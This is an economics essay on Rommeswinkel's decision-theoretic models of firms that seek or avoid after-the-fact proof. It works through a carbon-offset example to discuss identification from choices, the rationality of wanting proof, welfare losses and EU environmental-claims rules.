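Rommeswinkel writes that an observer can infer a firm's hidden interaction with a stakeholder from the firm's preferences over acts, which is a stronger claim than that a formula fits its choices. His 2025 slides list identifying a principal-agent relationship as a contribution of the work. If preferences over acts can identify such a relationship, some people who merely dislike unknown odds should violate the axioms.

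Choices among acts can sometimes rule out verification seeking. Suppose a firm gives a weight of 0.8 to the expected utility of an act and 0.2 to its worst result, because it doesn't entirely trust its probabilities. A bet of 20 megatons on {s, t} is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 20 = 9.6 to this firm, and a bet of 30 on w is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 30 = 9.6. An equal mixture of the two bets avoids 10 megatons in s and t and 15 in w. Its average is 12 and its worst result is 10, so it is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6. Every event is sensitive for this firm, so proof sufficiency would require the mixture to be worth 9.6. The firm violates proof sufficiency, so the observer can rule out verification seeking.

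But a verification-seeking firm could produce the same numbers. Suppose it can prove which state occurred unless a fire destroys its records, which it believes will happen with probability 0.2. After a fire, it gets credit only for the worst result; otherwise it gets credit for the actual result. It fails the test because the observer's list of states omits the fire. If the observer lists each of the three states with and without a fire, making six, the firm passes. A failed test may therefore mean only that the observer has described the states too coarsely.

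Passing the test proves even less. A firm with no audience might know only that offsets are plentiful with a probability of at least 0.6. If it judges each act by the least favorable probabilities, it values trees at 46, certificates at 40 and the nursery at 20, just as the verification seeker with quotes does, and the two firms agree on every other act as well. Every verification seeker has a counterpart like this, because its choices fit maxmin expected utility with a suitable set of probabilities. An observer who sees only choices among acts therefore cannot distinguish a fear of lacking proof afterward from a lack of knowledge beforehand.

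Economists have several other accounts of the second kind. Grant, Liu and Yang (2024), in *A Comment on Expected Uncertain Utility*, discuss a theory that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2014. In this theory, the chooser has probabilities for only some events and uses them to work out a lower and an upper bound for each act. Suppose a firm can put a probability of 0.6 on plentiful offsets but has no idea how likely s is compared with t. It would see certificates as avoiding between 60 and 100 megatons if offsets are plentiful, and 10 otherwise. If it counts only the lower bounds, certificates are worth 40, as they are to a verification seeker. If it counts only the upper bounds, they are worth 64, as they are to an obfuscation seeker whose opponent will have the register. The theory also allows values in between. It doesn't require anyone to prove anything, since the bounds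 reflect what the chooser cannot quantify in advance. *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility* also develops a theory of a chooser who has precise probabilities for some events and is not comfortable assigning them to the rest.

The two kinds of account differ slightly. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a firm that assigns a probability to plentiful offsets also assigns one to scarce offsets, so it values the nursery at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 48. A verification seeker that has only quotes values it at 20. This difference would identify a verification seeker that can prove only one of the two possibilities, but not one that expects a register to show which is true.

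*Coping With Ignorance* (Ghirardato 1995) models a chooser who knows that her list of states is too coarse, perhaps because of events she has not foreseen. Under its axioms, she uses a belief function, a capacity whose weights m(E) are never negative. The verification seeker's weights are also never negative. A firm that had never heard of buyers being pushed toward dirtier power, but suspected that certificates might have some hidden flaw, could therefore choose exactly like one that worried about its stakeholders.

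Even if the observer were sure that the firm's choices reflected an argument, the firm might be arguing with itself. Rommeswinkel points out that his models are special cases of a *dual-self* model by Chandrasekher and colleagues, in which an optimistic and a pessimistic self struggle over how to evaluate an act. In his reading, the optimist picks a collection of verifiable events that covers all the states, and the pessimist then assigns each event's whole probability to its worst state. This description fits a donor who answers only to her own conscience as well as it fits a company with hostile investors.

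### Asking about information as well

The rival accounts imply different choices when the available proofs change. The verification seeker puts a weight of 0.6 on {s, t} because the quotes will exist. If sellers stop issuing quotes, that weight falls to 0 and the firm switches from trees to Efficiency. A firm whose weights reflect a lack of prior knowledge has no reason to change them. An observer who sees how a firm ranks acts with and without the quotes can therefore tell which account fits, as long as the firm learns nothing about the market from the end of the quotes.

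Choices about information that arrives after the act would show the difference more directly. The verification seeker would pay up to 6 for the quotes, and the obfuscation seeker would pay up to 36 to stop the register. In Li's framework for such choices, people rank pairs, each made up of an act and the news that will arrive before its result. One of his examples is an economics student on the job market who carefully avoids online forums where others report their interviews. The student may have a fair idea of his overall chances and of how likely it is that employers want few people in his field, but not of his own chances if they do. Reading the reports could force him to think about that.

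Li proves that, within his framework, people avoid this kind of partial news exactly when they value a bet on an event at least as much as separate bets on two parts of it combined. The verification seeker's weights with quotes have this property, since {s, t} has a weight of 0.6 and {s} and {t} have none. If those weights came from ignorance, the firm would never pay for partial news, whereas a verification seeker would pay for the quotes. Li suggests that avoiding partial news could count as evidence of ambiguity aversion outside the laboratory, where experimenters cannot control what people know. By the same reasoning, paying for proof after the fact is evidence that ambiguity aversion does not fully explain the firm's choices, though a firm might also pay out of curiosity.

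### When proof depends on the act

The theorems also assume that the firm can prove the same events whichever act it chooses. Rommeswinkel's own example does not strictly satisfy this assumption. His firm proves that offsets are plentiful by showing the ones it has bought, which it could not do if it had spent its budget on Efficiency. This does not matter in the example, because Efficiency gives 40 megatons in every state, so the firm does not need to prove which state holds.

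Without the assumption that all acts share one set of proofs, five of the six possible rankings of the three acts fit verification seeking at the probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40. Depending on the proofs, trees are worth 10, 13, 43 or 46, certificates are worth anything from 10 to 42, and Efficiency is worth 40. The sixth ranking also fits if the observer doesn't know the odds of s against t. With a common set of proofs, certificates could never come first at these probabilities, because they are worth more than 40 only if the firm can tell t apart from s, and trees are then worth 46.

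The biseparable assumption would also fail. Suppose an unmonitored plantation avoids 70, 70 and 10 megatons in three states and a monitored one avoids 60, 60 and 5. If the firm can prove nothing about the first and everything about the second, it values them at 10 and 38 and chooses the monitored plantation, though it is worse in every state. No function that always ranks an act higher when it is better in every state can describe this firm. Managers who pick the program that is easiest to document may behave this way, and under the axioms they would be neither verification seekers nor obfuscation seekers.

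Rommeswinkel also made the assumption because he thought the analysis would be almost trivial if the observer knew which proofs came with each act. His earlier work with colleagues suggests otherwise. In their theory, the gardener's information depended on where she planted, and an observer could see which varieties each harvest would let her tell apart, but working out how much she valued that knowledge still took a theorem. A similar theory of proof might be feasible for projects whose monitoring is public.

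### Choices among menus

An older line of research uses choices among *menus*, sets of acts from which the chooser will later pick one, to infer what the chooser expects to learn. Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (2014) that choices among acts alone cannot reveal what an expected-utility maximizer expects to learn, since a single act leaves no later choice for the information to affect. Rommeswinkel can do without menus only because his firms depart from expected utility.

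Suppose a firm that maximizes expected utility can commit to trees now or keep both trees and Efficiency open until next month. If it expects to learn nothing before then, keeping both open is worth 46, the same as trees alone. If it expects to learn whether offsets are plentiful, keeping both open is worth 58, the value calculated earlier for a firm that learns this before choosing. A firm that would give something up to keep both options open must therefore be expecting news. Dillenberger and colleagues apply this to insider trading. When public news is not due until later, an employee who strictly prefers shares he can sell at once to shares he must hold may be expecting private news.

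Choices among menus uniquely determine both the information the chooser expects and the probabilities. If the information will simply tell the chooser which of several events has happened, a short procedure recovers those events. To find out whether the firm will be able to tell s from t, we can offer it a choice between an act that avoids 100 megatons in both states and a menu of two acts, one that avoids 100 only in s and one that avoids 100 only in t. If the firm will know which state is true, both offers are worth 60. If it won't, it will have to pick the act for s from the menu, which is worth 55, so it strictly prefers the first offer. With three states, three such comparisons are enough to recover the events.

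Choices among menus can also give evidence of a second person. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka (2025) study a principal who chooses a menu, decides what information to acquire, and leaves the final choice to an agent with different tastes. The principal sometimes prefers a smaller menu, to keep the agent from misusing it, and sometimes a larger one, to make use of the information. From these choices, Higashi and colleagues infer the principal's costs of learning and of managing the agent's bias. This is richer evidence of a hidden party than Rommeswinkel's observer has. But some of their axioms come from work on individual self-control, so the biased agent, like the hostile stakeholder, could be a part of the chooser.

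Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022), in *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, let the observer offer information together with menus. Their opening example is a scientist who was suspected of insider trading because his web searches about how regulators investigate it revealed what he already knew. Similarly, suppose the observer offers to tell the firm whether offsets are plentiful before it picks from the menu of trees and Efficiency. A firm with no other source would pay up to 12, while a firm that expects an insider to tell it anyway would pay nothing. Lu and Rommeswinkel show that menus of two acts are enough to find all the hidden information that could affect a choice, even if the observer doesn't know how the value of each act depends on the state. Information that would never change the best choice from any menu stays hidden.

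These methods reveal what the chooser expects to know before the final choice, whereas verification seekers care about what they can prove after it. One of Lu and Rommeswinkel's axioms excludes the second concern by requiring the chooser to be indifferent to any information that comes with a menu containing only one act. A firm that seeks verification violates this axiom, since it would pay 6 for quotes that arrive after it has committed to an act. An observer could still detect such a firm using offers already in their framework, by presenting the same single act with and without information and seeing whether the firm has a preference.

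## Whether seeking or avoiding proof is rational, and what it costs

A firm that pays for price quotes it will receive only after it has spent its budget may seem confused, since the quotes cannot change how much carbon dioxide it avoided. The argument that it is confused has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A reasonable chooser cares only about the consequences of an act.
2. Proof that arrives after the choice changes none of the consequences.
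3. Such proof is therefore worth nothing to a reasonable chooser, who will neither pay for it nor pay to prevent it, and will not let it affect the choice between acts.

The conclusion follows only if "consequences" means the same thing in both premises. If the consequences are megatons avoided, proof clearly doesn't change them, but it is less clear that a reasonable firm must care about nothing else. If they are anything that may happen to the chooser, as Savage allowed, it is easy to agree that only consequences matter, but having proof may be one of them.

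Rommeswinkel's formulas also have odd results that count against them even without this argument. Suppose the firm can prove nothing, and a better species of tree at the same price would avoid 90 megatons instead of 70 when offsets are plentiful, and still 10 when they are scarce. A verification seeker is indifferent between the two species, because it cannot rule out 10 megatons with either. If the better species avoided only 9.99 megatons when offsets were scarce, a verification seeker would choose the worse one. An obfuscation seeker that can always point to t does not care whether its certificates avoid 10 or 60 megatons in w.

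Neither firm ever strictly prefers an act that is no better than another in any state. But a firm can be indifferent between two acts even when one is better in some states and worse in none. Baccelli and Hartmann note that this is true of Choquet expected utility in general, the family to which both formulas belong.

### Audiences and later choices

Proof often has practical consequences, such as helping a company win customers or avoid losing a lawsuit. If customers pay only for megatons that can be proven, a company that chooses Efficiency over trees for lack of proof is maximizing its revenue. The choice gives up 6 megatons on average, which harms the climate but doesn't reduce the company's revenue.

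Proof may also guide later choices. A donor who reads a report on last year's gift can give more effectively this year, and Good's theorem explains why she wants the report.

A skeptic could say that these two explanations cover every real case, and some evidence supports this. Almost none of Eliaz and Schotter's students paid for information after making their choice. Even people who do pay for useless proof may be following a good habit. Checking results is useful in most of life, so a taste for it usually serves people well, but that doesn't justify the times it leads them to pay for proof they can't use.

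If the skeptic is right, the people in these cases were maximizing expected utility, and the argument against caring about proof does not apply to them. It applies only to someone who wants proof, or wants there to be none, despite having no audience and no later choice to make.

### Proof as a consequence

One could defend someone who prefers 40 provable megatons to 40 unprovable ones by counting proof as a consequence in itself. The preference would then be no stranger than preferring tea to coffee.

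Philosophers have defended other puzzling choices in the same way. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, someone offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when the largest is removed. These choices look inconsistent, because removing a piece the person would not have taken should not matter, but they make sense if the person thinks it is rude to take the largest piece. With two pieces left, the middle-sized one is the largest, so taking it is now rude and no longer the same option.

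Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine this kind of defense in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* One worry, which the psychologist Amos Tversky raised in 1975, is that outcomes can be described so that any choice fits the axioms, and the theory then rules nothing out. For example, a firm that plants trees on Mondays and chooses Efficiency on Tuesdays, with the same beliefs and the same proofs, would be consistent if "40 megatons on a Tuesday" counted as a separate outcome.

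Philosophers have proposed rules for when two outcomes count as different. John Broome's rule is that they differ only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This doesn't help here, because the dispute is about whether it is rational to prefer a proved 40 megatons to an unproved 40. Another rule, drawn from the work of James Dreier, is that outcomes differ if the person actually prefers one to the other. Under this rule, proof can make two outcomes different, but so can an arbitrary detail, such as whether something happens on a Tuesday, if the person cares about it.

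Baccelli and Mongin think such rules offer limited guidance. They ask instead whether someone can develop the new description into a proper theory. Often the new description saves an axiom only by making it inapplicable to the case. They want the axiom to require the puzzling choice, given the new outcomes.

Rommeswinkel's formula meets this standard well. If the outcome is the number of megatons the firm can prove, then without any proof, trees yield 10 in every state and Efficiency yields 40, so any theory on which more is better requires Efficiency. A firm that turned down free proof would contradict this description, and so would one whose choice changed with the day of the week.

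The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz generally prefers to keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he allows that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. For verification seeking, the two approaches predict the same choices but differ on how much the agent loses by them. A verification seeker always gets as much as it could have if the outcome is megatons provably avoided, but it may get much less if the outcome is megatons avoided.

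Baccelli and Mongin distinguish thin rationality, which requires that a person's choices fit together given their desires, from thick rationality, which requires that the desires themselves be justified. Seeking verification can be rational in the thin sense, but that doesn't show that proof is worth wanting. Whether it is rational in the thick sense probably depends on whom the act was meant to benefit.

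### What the people helped gain

A working well gives a village the same water whether or not the donor sees a photograph of it. If the photograph costs money that could have gone toward another well, villagers are worse off. A donor who wants proof for its own sake therefore seems to be acting for her own benefit.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument about donors. It defines a purely benevolent person as one who prefers A to B exactly when A is better. Someone who wants to make a difference instead considers how much better the world is because of her. These two attitudes can lead to different choices when the results are uncertain.

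In one of their examples, a coin flip determines how good the world will be:

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 and a bit more |

B is better than A, because both give an even chance of 10 and B's other result is slightly better. But A makes a difference of 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B makes a difference of either nothing or a little over 20. Someone who dislikes risk in the difference she makes will choose A. Greaves and colleagues conclude that her preferences are not purely benevolent, because they violate *stochastic dominance*, the requirement to prefer one option to another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level.

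They do not discuss proof, but verification seekers and obfuscation seekers also fail the test. A verification-seeking firm that will have only the price quotes as proof prefers avoiding 100 megatons in s and t (probability 0.6) to avoiding 100 megatons in s and w (probability 0.95). If the opponent can prove only {s, t} and {w}, an obfuscation-seeking firm prefers avoiding 100 megatons in t (probability 0.05) to avoiding 100 megatons in w (probability 0.40).

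The firm in the emissions example lacks proof because it cares about the difference it makes. A firm that cared only about the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would not need an audit, because scientists can measure that total. It would value every act at its expected utility and plant trees.

In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each make a safe gift or a risky one. A safe gift saves two lives but also does a little harm. A risky gift has an even chance of saving four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky gifts would work, so if both donors choose the risky gift, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. But if each donor dislikes risk about how much difference their own gift makes, both may choose the safe gift. The result is then certain to be worse, because they save the same four lives but also do some harm.

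Wanting proof makes this problem worse. If nobody would ever learn which of the risky gifts had worked, a donor who counts only what he can prove he did would value the risky gift at zero. He would choose the safe one even if it also did harm equivalent to losing 1.9 lives. If Rio and Renzo both chose this way, they would together do as much good as saving 0.2 lives, although they could have saved four and proved that they had done so as a pair.

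Greaves and colleagues suggest that many people who want to make a difference are seeking a more meaningful life, which is a different goal from benevolence, though they do not claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. Someone might want proof for the same reason. A retired doctor who would like to know whether her old patients recovered isn't doing anything wrong, as long as finding out doesn't leave anyone else worse off.

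Proof may also help donors stay motivated to give. Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic, so someone making a single donation should give it all to one charity. But he adds that some short-term risk aversion may be a reasonable way to stay motivated to give later. A donor who knows she will lose motivation without signs of success has a similar reason to pay for a report, which could also benefit the people she would help in the future.

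The villagers can also gain from proof if donors insist on it. Similarly, the verification-seeking firm switches from Efficiency to trees once it expects to have the quotes. The quotes don't directly help the climate, but they make the firm willing to choose a better act. Someone can therefore criticize verification seeking and still consistently support making more things provable.

### Destroying the evidence

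A further problem is that attitudes to proof can change. The donor in Alaoui's model wants to shred the report on her gift because she expects to become curious about it. To keep her later self from reading it, she would give up half of the gift's 50% chance of saving 100 people, so the gift would save 25 fewer people on average. A year later, she would value a gift with a 25% chance and a report as much as one with a 50% chance and no report.

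A dishonest clerk could exploit her by charging her to shred the report, secretly keeping a copy, and selling it to her a year later. She would then have paid twice when she could have read the report for free. If she suspected that the clerk would keep a copy, she would not pay for the shredding.

A donor who pays to destroy the envelope seems to do so because she expects to change her mind, rather than because she dislikes information. A donor who will always prefer doubt can leave the envelope sealed, and one who is always curious can open it, so neither would pay to destroy it. People who expect their preferences to change also take precautions such as not keeping cigarettes in the house, and we don't usually consider this irrational. But the donor is sacrificing other people's lives to stop herself from opening the envelope later.

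An obfuscation seeker whose preferences never change may still want to destroy evidence, because it worries about what other people will find. Suppose it has bought certificates and holds the only record showing that offsets were scarce. Shredding the record raises its credit from 10 megatons to 100 and has no effect on the atmosphere that year. But if the market stays the same, another firm that would have planted trees the following year could have read the record, switched to Efficiency, and avoided 40 megatons instead of 10.

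### How much is lost

Rommeswinkel measures the cost of these motives by the *welfare loss*, which is the expected utility given up when the chooser follows one of them instead of expected utility. If b is the act the firm chooses, the loss is

L = maxₐ E u(a) − E u(b),

where E is the average over states, using the firm's own probabilities. The loss is never negative, and it depends on which acts are available. The firm's choices alone usually don't reveal it, because they don't reveal all of its probabilities.

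With the usual probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, trees are the best choice. If nobody can prove anything, a verification seeker chooses Efficiency instead and loses 6 megatons, while an obfuscation seeker buys certificates and loses 4 megatons.

Neither verification nor obfuscation is always the worse motive. The table also shows the losses when the probabilities are 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, so that t is nearly certain and certificates are by far the best act.

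| What the firm or its opponent can prove | Verification seeker, t unlikely | Obfuscation seeker, t unlikely | Verification seeker, t nearly certain | Obfuscation seeker, t nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 59.4 | 0 |
| {s, t} | 0 | 4 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Every state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When t is nearly certain, the obfuscation seeker buys certificates because it can point to their best result, which almost always happens. The verification seeker avoids them because it cannot prove that this result happened. Rommeswinkel proves more generally that if two firms have the same attitude to risk, but one seeks verification and the other obfuscation, then either neither ever loses anything or each loses more than the other in some situations.

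Seeking or avoiding proof can forfeit nearly all of the achievable benefit. A verification seeker who will never learn the outcome would rather avoid 1 megaton for certain than have a 99.9999% chance of avoiding 100, and an obfuscation seeker can make an equally large error in the opposite direction.

Real firms are probably less extreme, but a moderate motive can lead to the same loss. Suppose a firm that can prove nothing values an act at a weighted average of its expected utility and its credit, with weight k on credit. Trees are then worth 46 − 36k and Efficiency is worth 40, so the firm chooses Efficiency when k is more than 1/6 and loses the full 6 megatons. An obfuscation seeker buys certificates once its weight on credit reaches about 12%.

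### When more proof makes things worse

A verification seeker never values an act less when it can prove more, but it can still make a worse choice. In one example, the probabilities are still 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, only trees and certificates are available, and certificates avoid 10.01 megatons in w instead of 10.

If the firm can prove nothing, it compares only each act's worst result, which is 10 for trees and 10.01 for certificates, so it buys certificates. They avoid about 99.4 megatons on average. This is the best the firm can do, so it loses nothing.

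Now suppose that a new study can prove s, the state in which buying certificates pushes other users toward dirtier power. The firm will have this proof with a probability of 0.005:

- Trees: 0.005 × 70 + 0.995 × 10 = 10.30
- Certificates: 0.005 × 60 + 0.995 × 10.01 ≈ 10.26

The firm plants trees, which avoid 69.7 megatons on average, a loss of about 29.7. By its own measure it is better off, because its best act is now worth 10.30 instead of 10.01. The proof has made it consider a rare state in which trees do better, but it still ignores the almost certain state, in which certificates avoid 30 megatons more.

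If a study could have proved t instead, the firm would have kept using certificates, so it matters which facts become provable as well as how many.

Obfuscation seekers can also choose worse when their opponents can prove more. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the three acts have their usual results. Certificates avoid 43 megatons on average, and trees and Efficiency avoid 40 each. If the opponent can prove nothing, the firm buys certificates and loses nothing. Now suppose the opponent becomes able to show, whenever it is true, that the state is not t, but cannot tell s from w. The firm can then claim only 60 megatons for certificates in those states, while it can still claim 70 for trees:

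- Trees: 70
- Certificates: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68

It plants trees and loses 3.

Rommeswinkel shows that this can happen with any increase in proof that stops short of making every event provable, provided it gives the firm or its opponent something new to use. Each such increase reduces the loss for some sets of acts and adds to it for others. Only full verifiability guarantees no loss, and in the emissions example that is impossible unless somebody finds a way to tell s from t.

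### Rules on environmental claims

These results complicate the case for requiring companies to prove what they claim. The plan that the European Parliament was considering in 2023 was adopted in 2024 as European Union Directive 2024/825. It bans generic claims such as "environmentally friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims, based on emissions offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the environment. Member states were due to apply the directive from September 27, 2026. A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required an independent verifier to check specific environmental claims before companies made them. Negotiations over it stalled in June 2025.

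Suppose a rule of this kind turns an obfuscation seeker into a verification seeker. With the usual probabilities and no proof available, the firm switches from certificates to Efficiency, and the average amount it avoids falls from 42 megatons to 40. If t is nearly certain, the average falls from about 99 to 40. If the rule comes with a source of price quotes, the firm plants trees, and the average rises from 42 to 46. So setting up a public register of offsets may be more useful than tightening the standard of proof.

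The ban on offset claims is different because a company cannot get around it by proving that its offsets worked. A company that wants to make claims about its products has to choose Efficiency even if it has the quotes. In the example, this means emissions fall by 6 megatons less.

Rommeswinkel suggests relying on traditional policies, such as taxes on fossil fuels and energy efficiency mandates, which reward actions instead of consequences. Their effects don't depend on what anyone can prove. But a mandate can require the wrong action. In this example, an efficiency mandate would lose the same 6 megatons, and the government would have to know which act was best to avoid that loss.

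All these figures use the firm's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Trees are better than Efficiency only if the probability of scarce offsets is less than one half. If the public has good reason to think this probability is 0.6, trees avoid 34 megatons on average, and a rule that pushes the firm toward Efficiency gains 6 megatons instead of losing 6. A firm that sells offsets or has already bought them might well be too optimistic. The firm and society may also value different things, as Rommeswinkel notes. For example, local people may care more about what a plantation does to their water supply than about the carbon it stores.

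Rommeswinkel also leaves out the costs of the policies. Suppose the quotes come out of the firm's emissions budget and the results from trees shrink in proportion. If the quotes take more than about 13% of the budget, trees avoid less than 40 megatons on average, and the firm would have done at least as well with Efficiency. For a firm that already maximizes expected utility, any compulsory spending on after-the-fact proof is a pure loss unless someone else can use the results.

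The case for requiring proof is stronger than the model implies for two other reasons. First, stakeholders in the model know which act the firm chose, so the model leaves out companies that falsely claim to have planted trees. Catching such companies is one of the main purposes of these rules. Second, proof can help people other than the firm. A public study of whether certificates work could guide every company that is considering them, and the welfare loss of the company that pays for the study doesn't include this benefit.

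But that benefit depends on people using the evidence, and they may not. Niehaus reports that the Hewlett Foundation ended a $12 million effort to promote evidence-based giving because it found that most donors weren't looking for the evidence.
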